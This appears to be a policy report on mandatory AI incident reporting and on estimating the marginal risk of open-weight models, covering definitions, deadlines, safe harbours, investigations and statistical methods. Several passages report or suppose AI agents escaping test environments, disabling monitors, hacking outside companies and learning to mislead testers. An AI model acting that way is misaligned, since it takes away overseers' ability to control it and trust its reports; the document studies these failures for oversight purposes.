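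This definition of a control incident depends on the limits each operator sets. Suppose two companies run the same agent, and it emails a stranger during a test. If one company had forbidden outside contact, it has a control incident, while the other, which had never thought about email, can say it had none. The guidance includes "implicit" limits, which helps, but companies will interpret them differently. A binding rule should add a short list of events that count as incidents regardless of the operator's policy, such as entering an outside system without permission, disabling a monitor or copying the model's weights.

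The guidance also excludes actions that an attacker directs, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. This exclusion makes sense for studying how models escape control, but most arguments about open models concern deliberate misuse. A reporting system built only on control incidents would collect almost nothing about fraud, malware or sexual images made without consent, and SB 53's threshold also leaves out most of these. A government that wants to measure marginal risk therefore needs a second category for misuse, with a threshold much lower than 50 deaths. The task force's planned system might fill part of this gap, because it is supposed to cover jailbreaks.

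Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than accidents. If a safeguard fails disastrously once in ten years but nearly fails 50 times a year, engineers can't learn much from the disasters alone, but they can look for a pattern in the near misses within months. The guidance defines a near miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. This test is loose because almost anything an agent does wrong could foreseeably lead to something worse.

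Opponents of a reporting law can fairly say that companies shouldn't be fined under definitions this unsettled. One answer is to put the general duty in the law and the examples in rules that a regulator revises every year. For the first year or two, the regulator could fine companies only for failing to report events on the short list. Delaying the law until the definitions are agreed would make agreement take longer, because people will learn largely from the reports which distinctions matter.

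### Who reports

All the binding rules in the table require developers to report. That works for an internal test at OpenAI, but an outside laboratory ran the test in which Gemini hacked three companies. A law could require the laboratory, the developer or both to report. Requiring both would produce some duplicates, which an official can merge in minutes. If each could assume that the other would report, neither might do so, and the victims might not learn of the incident until a newspaper covered it.

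When someone downloads an open model and uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital has the evidence, and a hosting company may have some if the attacker rented the model. Matias and Zhang's proposal to cover the whole chain of companies makes most sense for open models. Companies that run these models for customers should have to report incidents, and so should large organisations that suffer an attack.

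The US has been trying to create a duty of the second kind since 2022, when Congress passed a law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) says the rule will give companies such as power suppliers 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA had already missed Congress's deadline. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November. When the rule takes effect, CISA could ask victims whether an AI agent took part in the attack and which model it ran on. Many won't know, but the answers would be among the few official records of attacks with open models.

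It is also unclear who should act after a report. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the issues still to be clarified. If a bank's AI customer service agent starts sending money to the wrong people, the bank can switch it off but may not know why it made the payments. The developer of the underlying model might be able to work out why, but perhaps only if the bank shares its records.

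Members of the public should also be able to report incidents. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from them as well as from developers. Most of the public's reports will concern events far below the law's threshold, and some will be wrong. But a woman who finds a fake sexual image of herself online has no developer to report it for her, and her report may be the only evidence that someone misused an open image model.

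### Who receives the reports

NASA's role in aviation incident reporting keeps learning separate from punishment, and Wei and Heim discuss the same choice between regulatory and non-regulatory agencies for AI. A regulator can require companies to answer its questions, but companies may report more mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them.

No government has chosen a body without drawbacks to receive reports of AI incidents. California chose an emergency services office, which knows how to respond to disasters but has little experience of AI models. The EU's AI Office can fine the companies that send it reports. Michael is building the American system from the defence department, which also buys AI from some of the companies that will report to it. A developer might hesitate to give a customer a list of its product's failures. The department might also be tempted to classify reports that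 civilian agencies, hospitals or other developers need.

It would be better for a technical body, such as the American centre at NIST or Britain's AISI, to receive all reports and pass the most serious to a regulator. The law would have to specify which reports the body passes on; otherwise companies would have to guess which ones will reach the regulator. The body would also need a published emergency contact, so that reports of incidents like the Medicare breach don't go to a general inbox.

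### How fast

A 15-day deadline is too slow when other companies need a warning, but 72 hours is rarely long enough to find out why a model did something. The obvious solution is to ask for an early report of a few facts, which could be wrong in places, and a full account some weeks later. After the Australian breach, OpenAI said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its investigation first.

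A company that has signed the EU's code must make its first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A shorter deadline for a cybersecurity breach than for a death makes sense because an intruder who is still in a network can do more damage.

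All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. In the Philadelphia case, more than two months passed between the false tip and the notification, and for nearly all of that time Anthropic did not know what its model had done. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened the delay, which the police complained about, by perhaps a week.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident may reward companies for not looking. A company that checks its records twice a year can legally go months without reporting an incident that it would have had to report within days if it checked every night. To prevent this, the deadline could start when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident. Lawyers would argue over what that means, so it would help to add a simpler duty. Within, say, two weeks of any test in which an agent could reach the internet, the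 developer would have to search its records for contact with outside systems.

### What a report should contain

Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments should first decide what they will do with a report, because that determines both the deadline and the questions. A report meant to warn other companies should say what to look for and whether the danger has passed. One meant to help measure marginal risk should answer quite different questions:

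- Which model and version was involved, and were its weights public?
- Which safeguards were on?
- What did the model do, and what did people do?
- What harm followed, and who noticed it?
- Could the same person have done this with web search or an older model?

California asks for much less. Under SB 53, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. This is enough for an initial warning, but an official who received a hundred such reports would learn very little about whether open models had added to the harm.

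Anyone answering the longer list needs good records. Hoefer reports that, under the American guidance, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and look for the root cause. GovAI wants the law to specify which records developers must preserve. The duty to preserve them should apply from the start of a test, because a company that begins saving records after it notices a problem may already have deleted the important ones. Full logs can be enormous and may contain customers' data, so a reasonable rule might be to keep everything for 90 days and anything connected with an incident for five years.

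Victims have a related problem, since an attack by an AI agent doesn't identify the agent's developer. Merken and Scarcella mention further incidents that outside researchers allege involved agents linked to OpenAI. With better attribution, a victim could ask the right company to stop its agent immediately. Developers could register the internet addresses their test agents use, or have the agents carry an identifying signature. An agent that has escaped its controls might drop the signature, and someone running an open model privately wouldn't add one. Attribution will therefore work better for accidents with closed models than for misuse of open ones.

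Detailed reports can also help attackers. An account of how an agent escaped a test could show others how to repeat the escape, and a government database of every developer's weaknesses would be a valuable target for hackers. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. A government can reduce the danger further by leaving the most sensitive logs with the developer and letting investigators read them there. It can publish the lessons after the developer has fixed the flaw. A flaw in a model with open weights may have no complete fix, so the government may have to withhold some details indefinitely.

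### Protecting candid reports

A good incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible. The same legal exposure discourages companies from recording risks in the first place.

Suppose a company finds a failure that outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering. If it reports the failure, lawsuits will cost it $5 million. If it says nothing and somebody finds out, it will pay the same $5 million plus a $1 million fine. On average, silence costs $0.6 million, so a company that cares only about money will keep quiet.

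A safe harbour might reduce the cost of reporting to $1 million, which still isn't enough to make reporting the cheaper choice. But if whistleblowers and outside researchers raised the chance of discovery to 30%, silence would cost $1.8 million and the company would do better to report. Without the safe harbour, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 83%. So a safe harbour is worth much more in a country where people are likely to find out about incidents anyway.

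A badly written safe harbour would let a company escape responsibility for harm it caused, as critics worry. American medicine avoids this problem by protecting the analysis but not the facts. A hospital can send its study of a mistake to a patient safety organisation, and the patient's lawyers generally can't use that study in court, but they can still get the medical records and question the surgeon. An AI law could do the same by keeping the developer's report out of lawsuits while leaving the original logs and emails available to the court.

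A company should lose the protection if it reports late, leaves out something important or fails to fix the problem. The protection shouldn't cover deliberate wrongdoing or prevent the regulator from ordering the company to stop a dangerous test. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which is sensible because nobody yet knows how much protection AI companies need before they speak freely. The government could compare the number and quality of reports before and after the pilot begins.

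Victims may also need legal protection. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in November the task force discussed how to get critical infrastructure companies to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. A hospital that discloses that an AI agent got into its network might face lawsuits from patients and questions from its insurer. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the federal law on sharing cyber information was due to expire in December. If Congress let it lapse, companies would have less reason to share what they know at a time when the government was asking them to share more.

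### Who investigates

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigate. GovAI says that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. A company that invites investigators can usually decide what they see, and it may not invite them next time. GovAI also notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent external investigation.

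*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, to investigate incidents, when they could use established incident response firms. Those firms know more about tracing an intruder through a network, but METR probably knows more about why a model would try to leave a test. A serious case needs both kinds of expertise, and somebody other than the developer should choose the team.

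The US National Transportation Safety Board is the usual template for a body that investigates AI incidents. It investigates aircraft accidents and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone, and courts can't admit its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An equivalent for AI would need the power to demand logs, interview staff and rerun the model under the same conditions. Since AI specialists are hard to hire, it might be cheaper to begin with a small permanent team at an existing institute and bring in outsiders for each case. An institute that had tested the model before the incident should let others lead the investigation, since its tests might have missed something.

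Politicians may investigate as well. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to examine AI companies and push for new rules after the hacks, while Republicans complain that federal agencies aren't enforcing existing laws. Congressional hearings can force a company to answer in public, but they are a poor way to find out why a model misbehaved, because witnesses prepare with their lawyers and most of the useful evidence is in logs.

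A few months after an investigation, someone should check that the developer has fixed the problem. Other developers also need to learn from the investigation, since several companies had similar accidents in 2026.

### Too many reports

Companies already complain, with good reason, about how many reports they must file. Healey cites a federal count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents. Of the 22 federal agencies with reporting requirements, only three accept another agency's form. From January 2027, a developer might have to report one incident to California, New York, Illinois, the EU and the White House, with different deadlines and definitions, and its engineers would have to fill in the forms while trying to stop an agent.

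A common form would solve much of this, and each authority could add a page of its own questions for the later report. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict, but there is no binding federal rule yet.

The government can also receive too many reports, especially if it asks for near misses. Suppose a large developer reports 5,000 near misses, 100 control incidents and two serious incidents a year. If an official spends four hours on each near miss or control incident and 500 hours on each serious incident, this one company's reports would take 21,400 hours a year, or about 13 officials working full time, mostly on near misses.

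Tiered triggers would reduce the work by matching the report to the event. One workable set might be:

| Event | Example | What the developer sends |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury, or a danger that is still going on | An agent is active inside a hospital's network | A warning within 24 hours, then a full report |
| An uninstructed action that reaches an outsider | The Hugging Face breach or the visa applications | A first report within 72 hours, then a full report |
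| A control failure inside the company | An agent disables a monitor during a test | One report within 30 days |
| A near miss | A filter stops an agent from leaving a test | Totals every three months, and full records of a random sample |

If officials read one near miss in 50, the work in the example falls to 1,800 hours a year, about one full-time job. They should choose the sample themselves from the developer's log, because the developer might otherwise send only the least revealing cases. They should also be able to ask for more cases when the totals change suddenly.

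The tiers need an agreed way to judge severity, which NIST, NSA and CISA list as an area for future work. A company might put an incident in a lower tier to get more time. The regulator could check a few lower-tier reports each year against the original logs, and treat an honest mistake more leniently than a pattern of mistakes. When a company isn't sure which tier applies, it should use the one with the shorter deadline and be able to downgrade the report later without a penalty.

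## Estimating risk from incident reports

Once a government collects incident reports, people will chart the totals, as the press already does. Booth (2026) reported in *Time* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024. A reader could easily conclude that AI was becoming more dangerous.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often a given amount of use does harm. If use triples while the harm per use halves, the count rises by 50% even though each use has become safer.

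Dividing the number of reported incidents by the amount of AI news doesn't solve this. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation on data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that reported incidents had stayed stable as a share of all AI news events. But if a stock market boom doubled the amount of AI news, that share would halve even though the risk hadn't changed.

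### The public collections

The AI Incident Database is the best-known collection of incident reports. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group them into numbered incidents. The latest number in mid-November 2026 was 1,828. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media reach the database, almost all of them through English-language articles. One person often submits most of the articles about an incident, and one such volunteer admitted to stopping when they ran out of time. The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of an incident's importance.

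The editors' interests also affect the count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the database added between May and July. At least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, because Atherton searched its local news and worked backwards. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with roughly 17,000 entries by mid-September 2026, because software compiles it. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and passes on events whose coverage mentions AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. An article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become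 a separate entry.

The hazards inflate the total. In September 2026 they included a Chinese minister's warning about foreign spies and three entries within two days about AI executives who warned of the dangers or called for a slowdown. A government counting harm should at least exclude the hazards.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a third project, which uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, severity and type of risk. The project adds no incidents of its own, so finding the same trend in both sources is not independent confirmation. In a trial with ten incidents, two expert reviewers agreed only modestly on severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Counting only "severe" incidents would therefore add another source of error.

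AIAAIC, a smaller volunteer collection, is skewed toward the US, which accounted for 46.9% of its incidents according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

An estimate can depend more on what researchers count than on which collection of incidents they use. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm among US users. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, but a few of these summarised so many conversations that the estimate was about 10,000 to 110,000 cases.

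### Estimating what nobody recorded

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists can net some, tag them, put them back and net again. If 30% of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about 30% of the fish in the lake. The same method can estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists of them.

Imagine that one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 15 appear on both. The first list contains 15 of the second list's 50, or 30%, so its 60 incidents should be about 30% of the total:

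Estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 different incidents, so about 105 of the estimated 200 went unrecorded. With only 15 matches, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 130 to 270.

Researchers use more elaborate versions of this method where complete records don't exist. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that the records contain between 53% and 72% of fatal incidents, but between 62% and 81% of the deaths. The missing incidents therefore probably involved fewer deaths on average than the recorded ones. AI records may also miss more of the smaller incidents, since a $25 million fraud is more likely to make the news than a $500 one.

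The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists of AI incidents violate this assumption because they draw on the same newspapers. A famous case appears on both lists, and a fraud that the victim mentioned only to a bank appears on neither. The shared sources increase the overlap, which makes the estimate of 200 too low. If the overlap would have been 10 without them, the estimate should have been 300. The estimate is also a poor measure of harm that never reaches a journalist.

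Missing matches has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. Two lists may describe the same scam under different names and dates, and an analyst who missed three of the 15 matches would estimate 250 incidents. Shared sources are probably the bigger problem for AI, but anyone publishing an estimate should have a second person check the matches.

A government can improve its estimate by comparing lists with different origins, such as developers' mandatory reports and fraud complaints to the police. A third list lets analysts estimate how strongly two of the lists depend on each other, though it can't reveal incidents that none of the three could have included. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to AI agents' actions that are missing from incomplete logs. It uses synthetic data, which is a sensible start because the researcher can know the right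 answer.

### From counts to rates

Suppose that 30 of the 95 known incidents in the example involve open models and 65 involve closed ones. Closed models have more than twice as many incidents, but people may also use them much more. Dividing each count by that model type's share of use, in percentage points, gives an incident rate for each type.

| Open models' share of use | Open incidents per point of use | Closed incidents per point of use |
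|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 0.81 |
| 32% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 1.08 |

If open models account for 10% of use, they look about four times as risky as closed ones, but if they account for 40%, they look safer. Estimates of their share vary at least this much between sources, so the same incidents could support either conclusion. Honest reporting would therefore include the whole table.

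The rates also assume that the lists include the same share of open-model and closed-model incidents. If they include 60% of closed-model incidents but only 30% of open-model ones, the true totals are about 108 closed and 100 open. If open models account for 40% of use, they would then have 2.5 incidents per percentage point of use and closed models 1.8, which reverses the comparison in the last row.

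A share of use is a reasonable denominator for accidents, since every conversation gives a model another chance to make a mistake. It works less well for crime, where the number of people attempting it matters more. That number is hard to estimate because attackers don't register and most failed attacks go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they concluded that the data could not support a trend for either.

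"Government Funding and Market Surveillance for Measuring the Risks of Foundation Models" argues that trends are more reliable than levels, because a bias that stays the same cancels out when an analyst compares two years. In its self-harm example, the paper estimates that US users had 4 million relevant conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

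That fall is less informative than it looks. The researchers calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's own figures for how often its models responded badly, and they applied those figures to every company's chatbots. The fall in the rate therefore reflects only OpenAI's account of its own improvement. That account may well be true, but the incident databases provide almost no evidence for it.

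The biases may also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention brings in more reports, while journalists may lose interest as AI becomes routine. Companies' misuse figures also rise when they spend more on detection. An analyst comparing two years should check whether public attention, press interest or detection spending changed between them.

### Which model, and did it matter?

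To attribute an incident to an open or closed model, an analyst has to know which model was involved. Most titles in Atherton's list name either a closed product, such as ChatGPT or Grok, or no model. The largest group, with 27 entries, is scams and impersonation, and someone who hears a cloned voice on the phone cannot tell which software made it.

Even expert victims of an incident may not know which models were involved. In October 2026, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit Epoch AI's website. Trajectory said the agents were publicly available frontier models, but Epoch AI named none in its report because it had not verified which they were. This was fair to the developers, but it means the incident cannot be counted against any particular model.

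Some records name a company but not the model inside its product. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links 1,901 incidents to the companies that provided or deployed each system, but not to the suppliers of components such as a foundation model. This is suitable for the paper's purpose of comparing incidents with what companies tell investors. In a study of open models, however, the same method would attribute a bank chatbot's failure to the bank and leave out the model's supplier.

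*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen et al., 2026) describes a case from Almendralejo, Spain, where students used a commercial app to make fake nude images of their classmates. An incident report that names only the app doesn't show whether the model behind it was open, and the girls in the pictures couldn't have reported this because they had never used the app.

Guessing whether an unnamed model was open or closed can change which type looks riskier. If 20 of the 65 "closed" incidents named no model, and an analyst assumed they were closed because closed products are better known, the true split could be as far off as 50 open and 45 closed. At 40% of use, open models would then look considerably riskier instead of safer, with 1.25 incidents per percentage point of use against 0.75 for closed models. It is better to keep an "unknown" column and publish the results with all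 the unknowns counted as open and with all of them counted as closed. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends similar bounds for unreported incidents, with the bounds widening as the share of missing reports grows.

The analyst also has to decide whether the model made a difference. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats an incident as a chain of causes, including training and design choices and conditions around the agent. For misuse, the model made a difference only if the person could not have done the same harm without it. If open models account for 20% of use, counting all 30 open-model incidents and all 65 closed-model incidents makes open models look nearly twice as risky. If reviewers decided that the model made a difference in only 6 of the open-model incidents and 26 of the closed-model ones, the two rates would be almost equal, at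 0.30 and 0.33 incidents per percentage point of use.

Reviewers will often disagree about what caused an incident. Jiao and colleagues had two people classify 1,331 incidents involving children. On a sample of 150, their agreement score for what had failed was 0.67, which is conventionally just enough for tentative conclusions. A government should have at least two people judge each case independently and publish how often they agreed.

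Closed models can also have more reported incidents simply because their developers have records to search. Someone who runs an open model at home may be the one causing the harm, and the victim sees only the result.

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* cites Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, as saying that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one.

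### Independent reports on open models and agents

In October 2026, Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab published a memo by Matias and Zhang responding to New York's RAISE Act. They argue that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They would assess how independently an agent acts, where people deploy it and which tools it can use, instead of relying on computing thresholds. By that standard, a small open model with access to a company's payments deserves more attention than a much larger one that only writes poems.

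The memo also warns that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results, may learn to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. Investigators should therefore rely on tamper-resistant logs instead of an agent's own account, but the owner of a privately run open model may not have kept any.

Matias and Zhang think the New York law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They propose infrastructure that makes reporting easier, common standards for reports and their analysis, and strict rules on conflicts of interest. These are good ideas, but easier reporting will produce more reports even if the number of incidents stays the same. A government should mark the date of any such reform on its charts and be cautious about comparing report counts from before and after it.

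McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, advises governments to start by collecting reports of AI security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing security data and would meet less political resistance. That may be the quickest way to start, but the reports would miss most fake sexual images and many frauds, so they would not be a reliable basis for judging the overall risk of open models.

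### Lessons from drugs and vehicles

Drug regulators have long worked with incomplete reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of drugs' side effects, much as it collects reports about medical devices. But many side effects go unreported, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug.

Regulators partly get around this problem by comparing the mix of reports. Suppose 12 of the 30 open-model incidents involve fake sexual images (40%), compared with 13 of the 65 closed-model incidents (20%). Such images are then twice as common among the open-model reports, regardless of how much each kind of model is used. Under-reporting doesn't distort the comparison either, provided that open-model incidents of every type go unreported at the same rate. The comparison works well for deciding what to investigate next, but it doesn't measure risk. If open models caused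 less fraud, fake sexual images would make up a larger share of their incidents even if the number of images stayed the same.

The FDA can estimate actual rates of harm from insurance claims and medical records, which also cover people who took a drug and stayed well. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the records of companies that host models. These would help estimate the rate of accidents in business use but would miss privately run copies.

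Road safety officials start with the harm. In the US, they try to count every fatal crash, estimate the rest from a sample of police reports, and compare the results with the miles people drive. A government could do something similar for fraud. If the police receive 100,000 complaints a year, investigators could choose 1,000 at random and try to establish whether the fraudster used AI, which model it was and whether it mattered. Finding an open model in 30 of them would suggest about 3,000 cases nationally, or between about 1,900 and 4,100 after allowing for sampling error. At one working day per case, the work would occupy about five people for a year. The estimate would include frauds that no newspaper covered but not those that victims never reported, and investigators would fail to identify the model in many cases.

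Officials can also test how well a method estimates missing cases. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) estimates how many crashes involved an animal that the police record doesn't mention. To test the method, the researchers relabelled 25%, 50% or 75% of confirmed animal crashes as ordinary ones and compared the estimated undercount with the known one. An AI agency could hide some confirmed incidents in the same way before relying on an estimate of the missing ones.

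Several groups of reporters can find more incidents than one group can. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that US aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Reporting of AI incidents is unlikely to become that complete soon, because bird strikes happen in front of professional pilots and often dent the aircraft.

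Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, also recommend combining mandatory reports of severe events with voluntary reports of milder ones. Officials should keep the two totals separate, because the mandatory count may be nearly complete for closed models, while the voluntary one will depend on who chooses to report.

The biggest obstacle to copying these systems is the denominator, which is the amount of use. A pharmacy records each prescription, and a car has an odometer and a number plate. A model on a private computer has nothing comparable, so even a very good reporting system will give more reliable incident rates for closed models than for open ones.

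### Rare catastrophes and near misses

None of these methods can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. If no such event has occurred in n years, the 95% upper confidence limit on its annual rate is about 3/n. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.3 a year, or roughly one every three years. Ruling out a rate above 0.01 a year would take about 300 years without one, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

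Near misses can supply part of the missing evidence. *Quantifying Automation Risk* separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure leads to harm. A log of failures that a safeguard caught shows how often the system fails, even when no harm follows.

For example, agents at one company might try to leave their test environment 500 times a year. If the first barrier stops 99% of attempts, five get through. If a second barrier stops 98% of those, the company should expect 0.1 escapes a year, or one a decade.

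The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the barriers fail independently. An agent capable enough to get past the first may also be good at getting past the second. If it succeeds at the second barrier half the time, the company should expect 2.5 escapes a year, 25 times the number expected if the barriers fail independently. Engineers can test the assumption by letting agents past the first barrier in an isolated system and measuring how often the second one holds.

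Public collections of incident reports provide little evidence about near misses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that these collections did not track them and paid comparatively little attention to catastrophic risks. The AI Incident Database now accepts near harms, but it can include only those that become public, and most of the useful ones are in developers' logs.

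Near-miss reports are also more useful for estimating the risk of accidents than of deliberate attacks, since someone who tries and fails to build a weapon with an open model is unlikely to report it. The police could record which models they find on computers seized from people who planned such attacks, but there would be few cases, and none from attackers who escaped notice. Bommasani and colleagues argue in the California report that policymakers should use modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm. For catastrophes, policymakers will have to rely mainly on the first three.

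## Deciding when the evidence is incomplete

There is no data on catastrophes that have never happened, and even for common harms such as fraud, the evidence will stay patchy for years. Governments still have to decide what to do about open models, because leaving the rules as they are is also a decision. In July 2024, NTIA published a plan for making these decisions with incomplete evidence. Researchers and investors have since argued about how much evidence a government needs before it acts, and whether that depends on the kind of rule.

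### The plan of July 2024

NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence about models, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and consider acting once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the risks need only "sufficiently outweigh" the benefits. NTIA defined neither phrase, so officials would have had to choose the margin themselves.

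NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. Its *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* attributes this partly to models changing too fast for anyone to extrapolate from the current ones. NTIA also could not say whether open weights helped attackers more than defenders, or how much they lowered the barriers to chemical and biological weapons. It expected openness to increase both benefits and risks.

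NTIA also argued that a ban would cut off evidence, because researchers, regulators and companies learn about open models by using them. This is a fair argument against a broad ban but a weaker one against withholding a single model, since the developer could still give vetted researchers the weights.

For each risk, including unlikely ones, the government would keep a file listing one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses. The indicators could be technical, such as a test score, or social, such as how easily people can buy a dangerous material. NTIA warned against relying on a model's size. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, yet only the older model was large enough to meet the government's definition of a "dual-use foundation model".

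### One risk from indicator to response

NTIA's *Appendix* works through the risk that models will let more people in the US build a weapon. It uses two indicators. One is how much training a person needs to build the weapon with a model's help, and the other is how hard the materials are to get. Experts would estimate both by red-teaming the leading open and closed models. The agency in charge would then look up its options in a grid:

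| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
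| Specialist supplier, light rules | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy rules | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for certain classes of model. "Materials" means restricting what people can buy. "Fine-tuning" means controls on customers who retrain closed models on, for example, biological data. If someone with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon from unrestricted supplies, the agency would consider restricting either the models or the supplies.

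NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration. A real version would need to account for what a model adds to people's existing abilities, because the columns record only what people can do with the model. If a person with a master's degree could already build the weapon from textbooks, an agency following the grid would still restrict models. The agency could fix this by finding the right cell twice, once for people with web search and existing open models and once for people who also have the new model. It would act on the model only if the second cell was worse than the first.

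The timing of the threshold matters as much as its level. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back, so a threshold that trips when an open model becomes dangerous trips too late. The agency has to watch closed models instead and start early enough to finish before open ones catch up. If closed models improve at a steady rate, the score that should trigger a response is:

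Threshold = dangerous score − monthly improvement × (months needed to respond − months open models lag)

In an invented example, a model that scores 60 on some test is dangerous, closed models gain two points a month, open models trail by four months, and the government needs six months to respond. The threshold should be 60 − 2 × (6 − 4) = 56, measured on the best closed model. If the lag turned out to be three months, the threshold would be 54. With a four-month lag, a government that had prepared its response and needed only three months could wait until closed models reached 60 and still have a month to spare.

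An early threshold produces more false alarms, because some of the models that cross it will never become dangerous. These false alarms are tolerable if the first response is mild, such as further testing and a warning to defenders, and if the agency requires stronger evidence before it restricts anything.

The cyber tests of 2026 show how this would have worked. A file on the risk of automated break-ins could have used The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated network, as its indicator. The threshold could have been one complete attack. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, would have reached that threshold in April. An agency watching only open models would have had to wait for Kimi K3's results in July, about a week before the model's weights were due for release.

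If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, one of them could match GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the harder range, Zero Energy, by spring or early summer 2027. The prepared response can't rely on stopping the release, since the developer may well be Chinese. It should include steps the government can take at home, such as getting software companies to use the closed model to find and fix flaws in their software before the release, and telling hospitals which systems to update. For an American developer, it could add a hold on the release of, say, 60 days that expires unless new test results justify extending it.

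### What happened to the plan

NTIA wrote its report under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which also required developers of some powerful models to give the government their red-teaming results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Casper and colleagues wrote the next month that the revocation might permanently stall a Commerce Department proposal for reports on models and computing.

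A narrower scheme with similar parts arrived in June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework. So for one risk, the US has an indicator, a secret threshold and a voluntary response.

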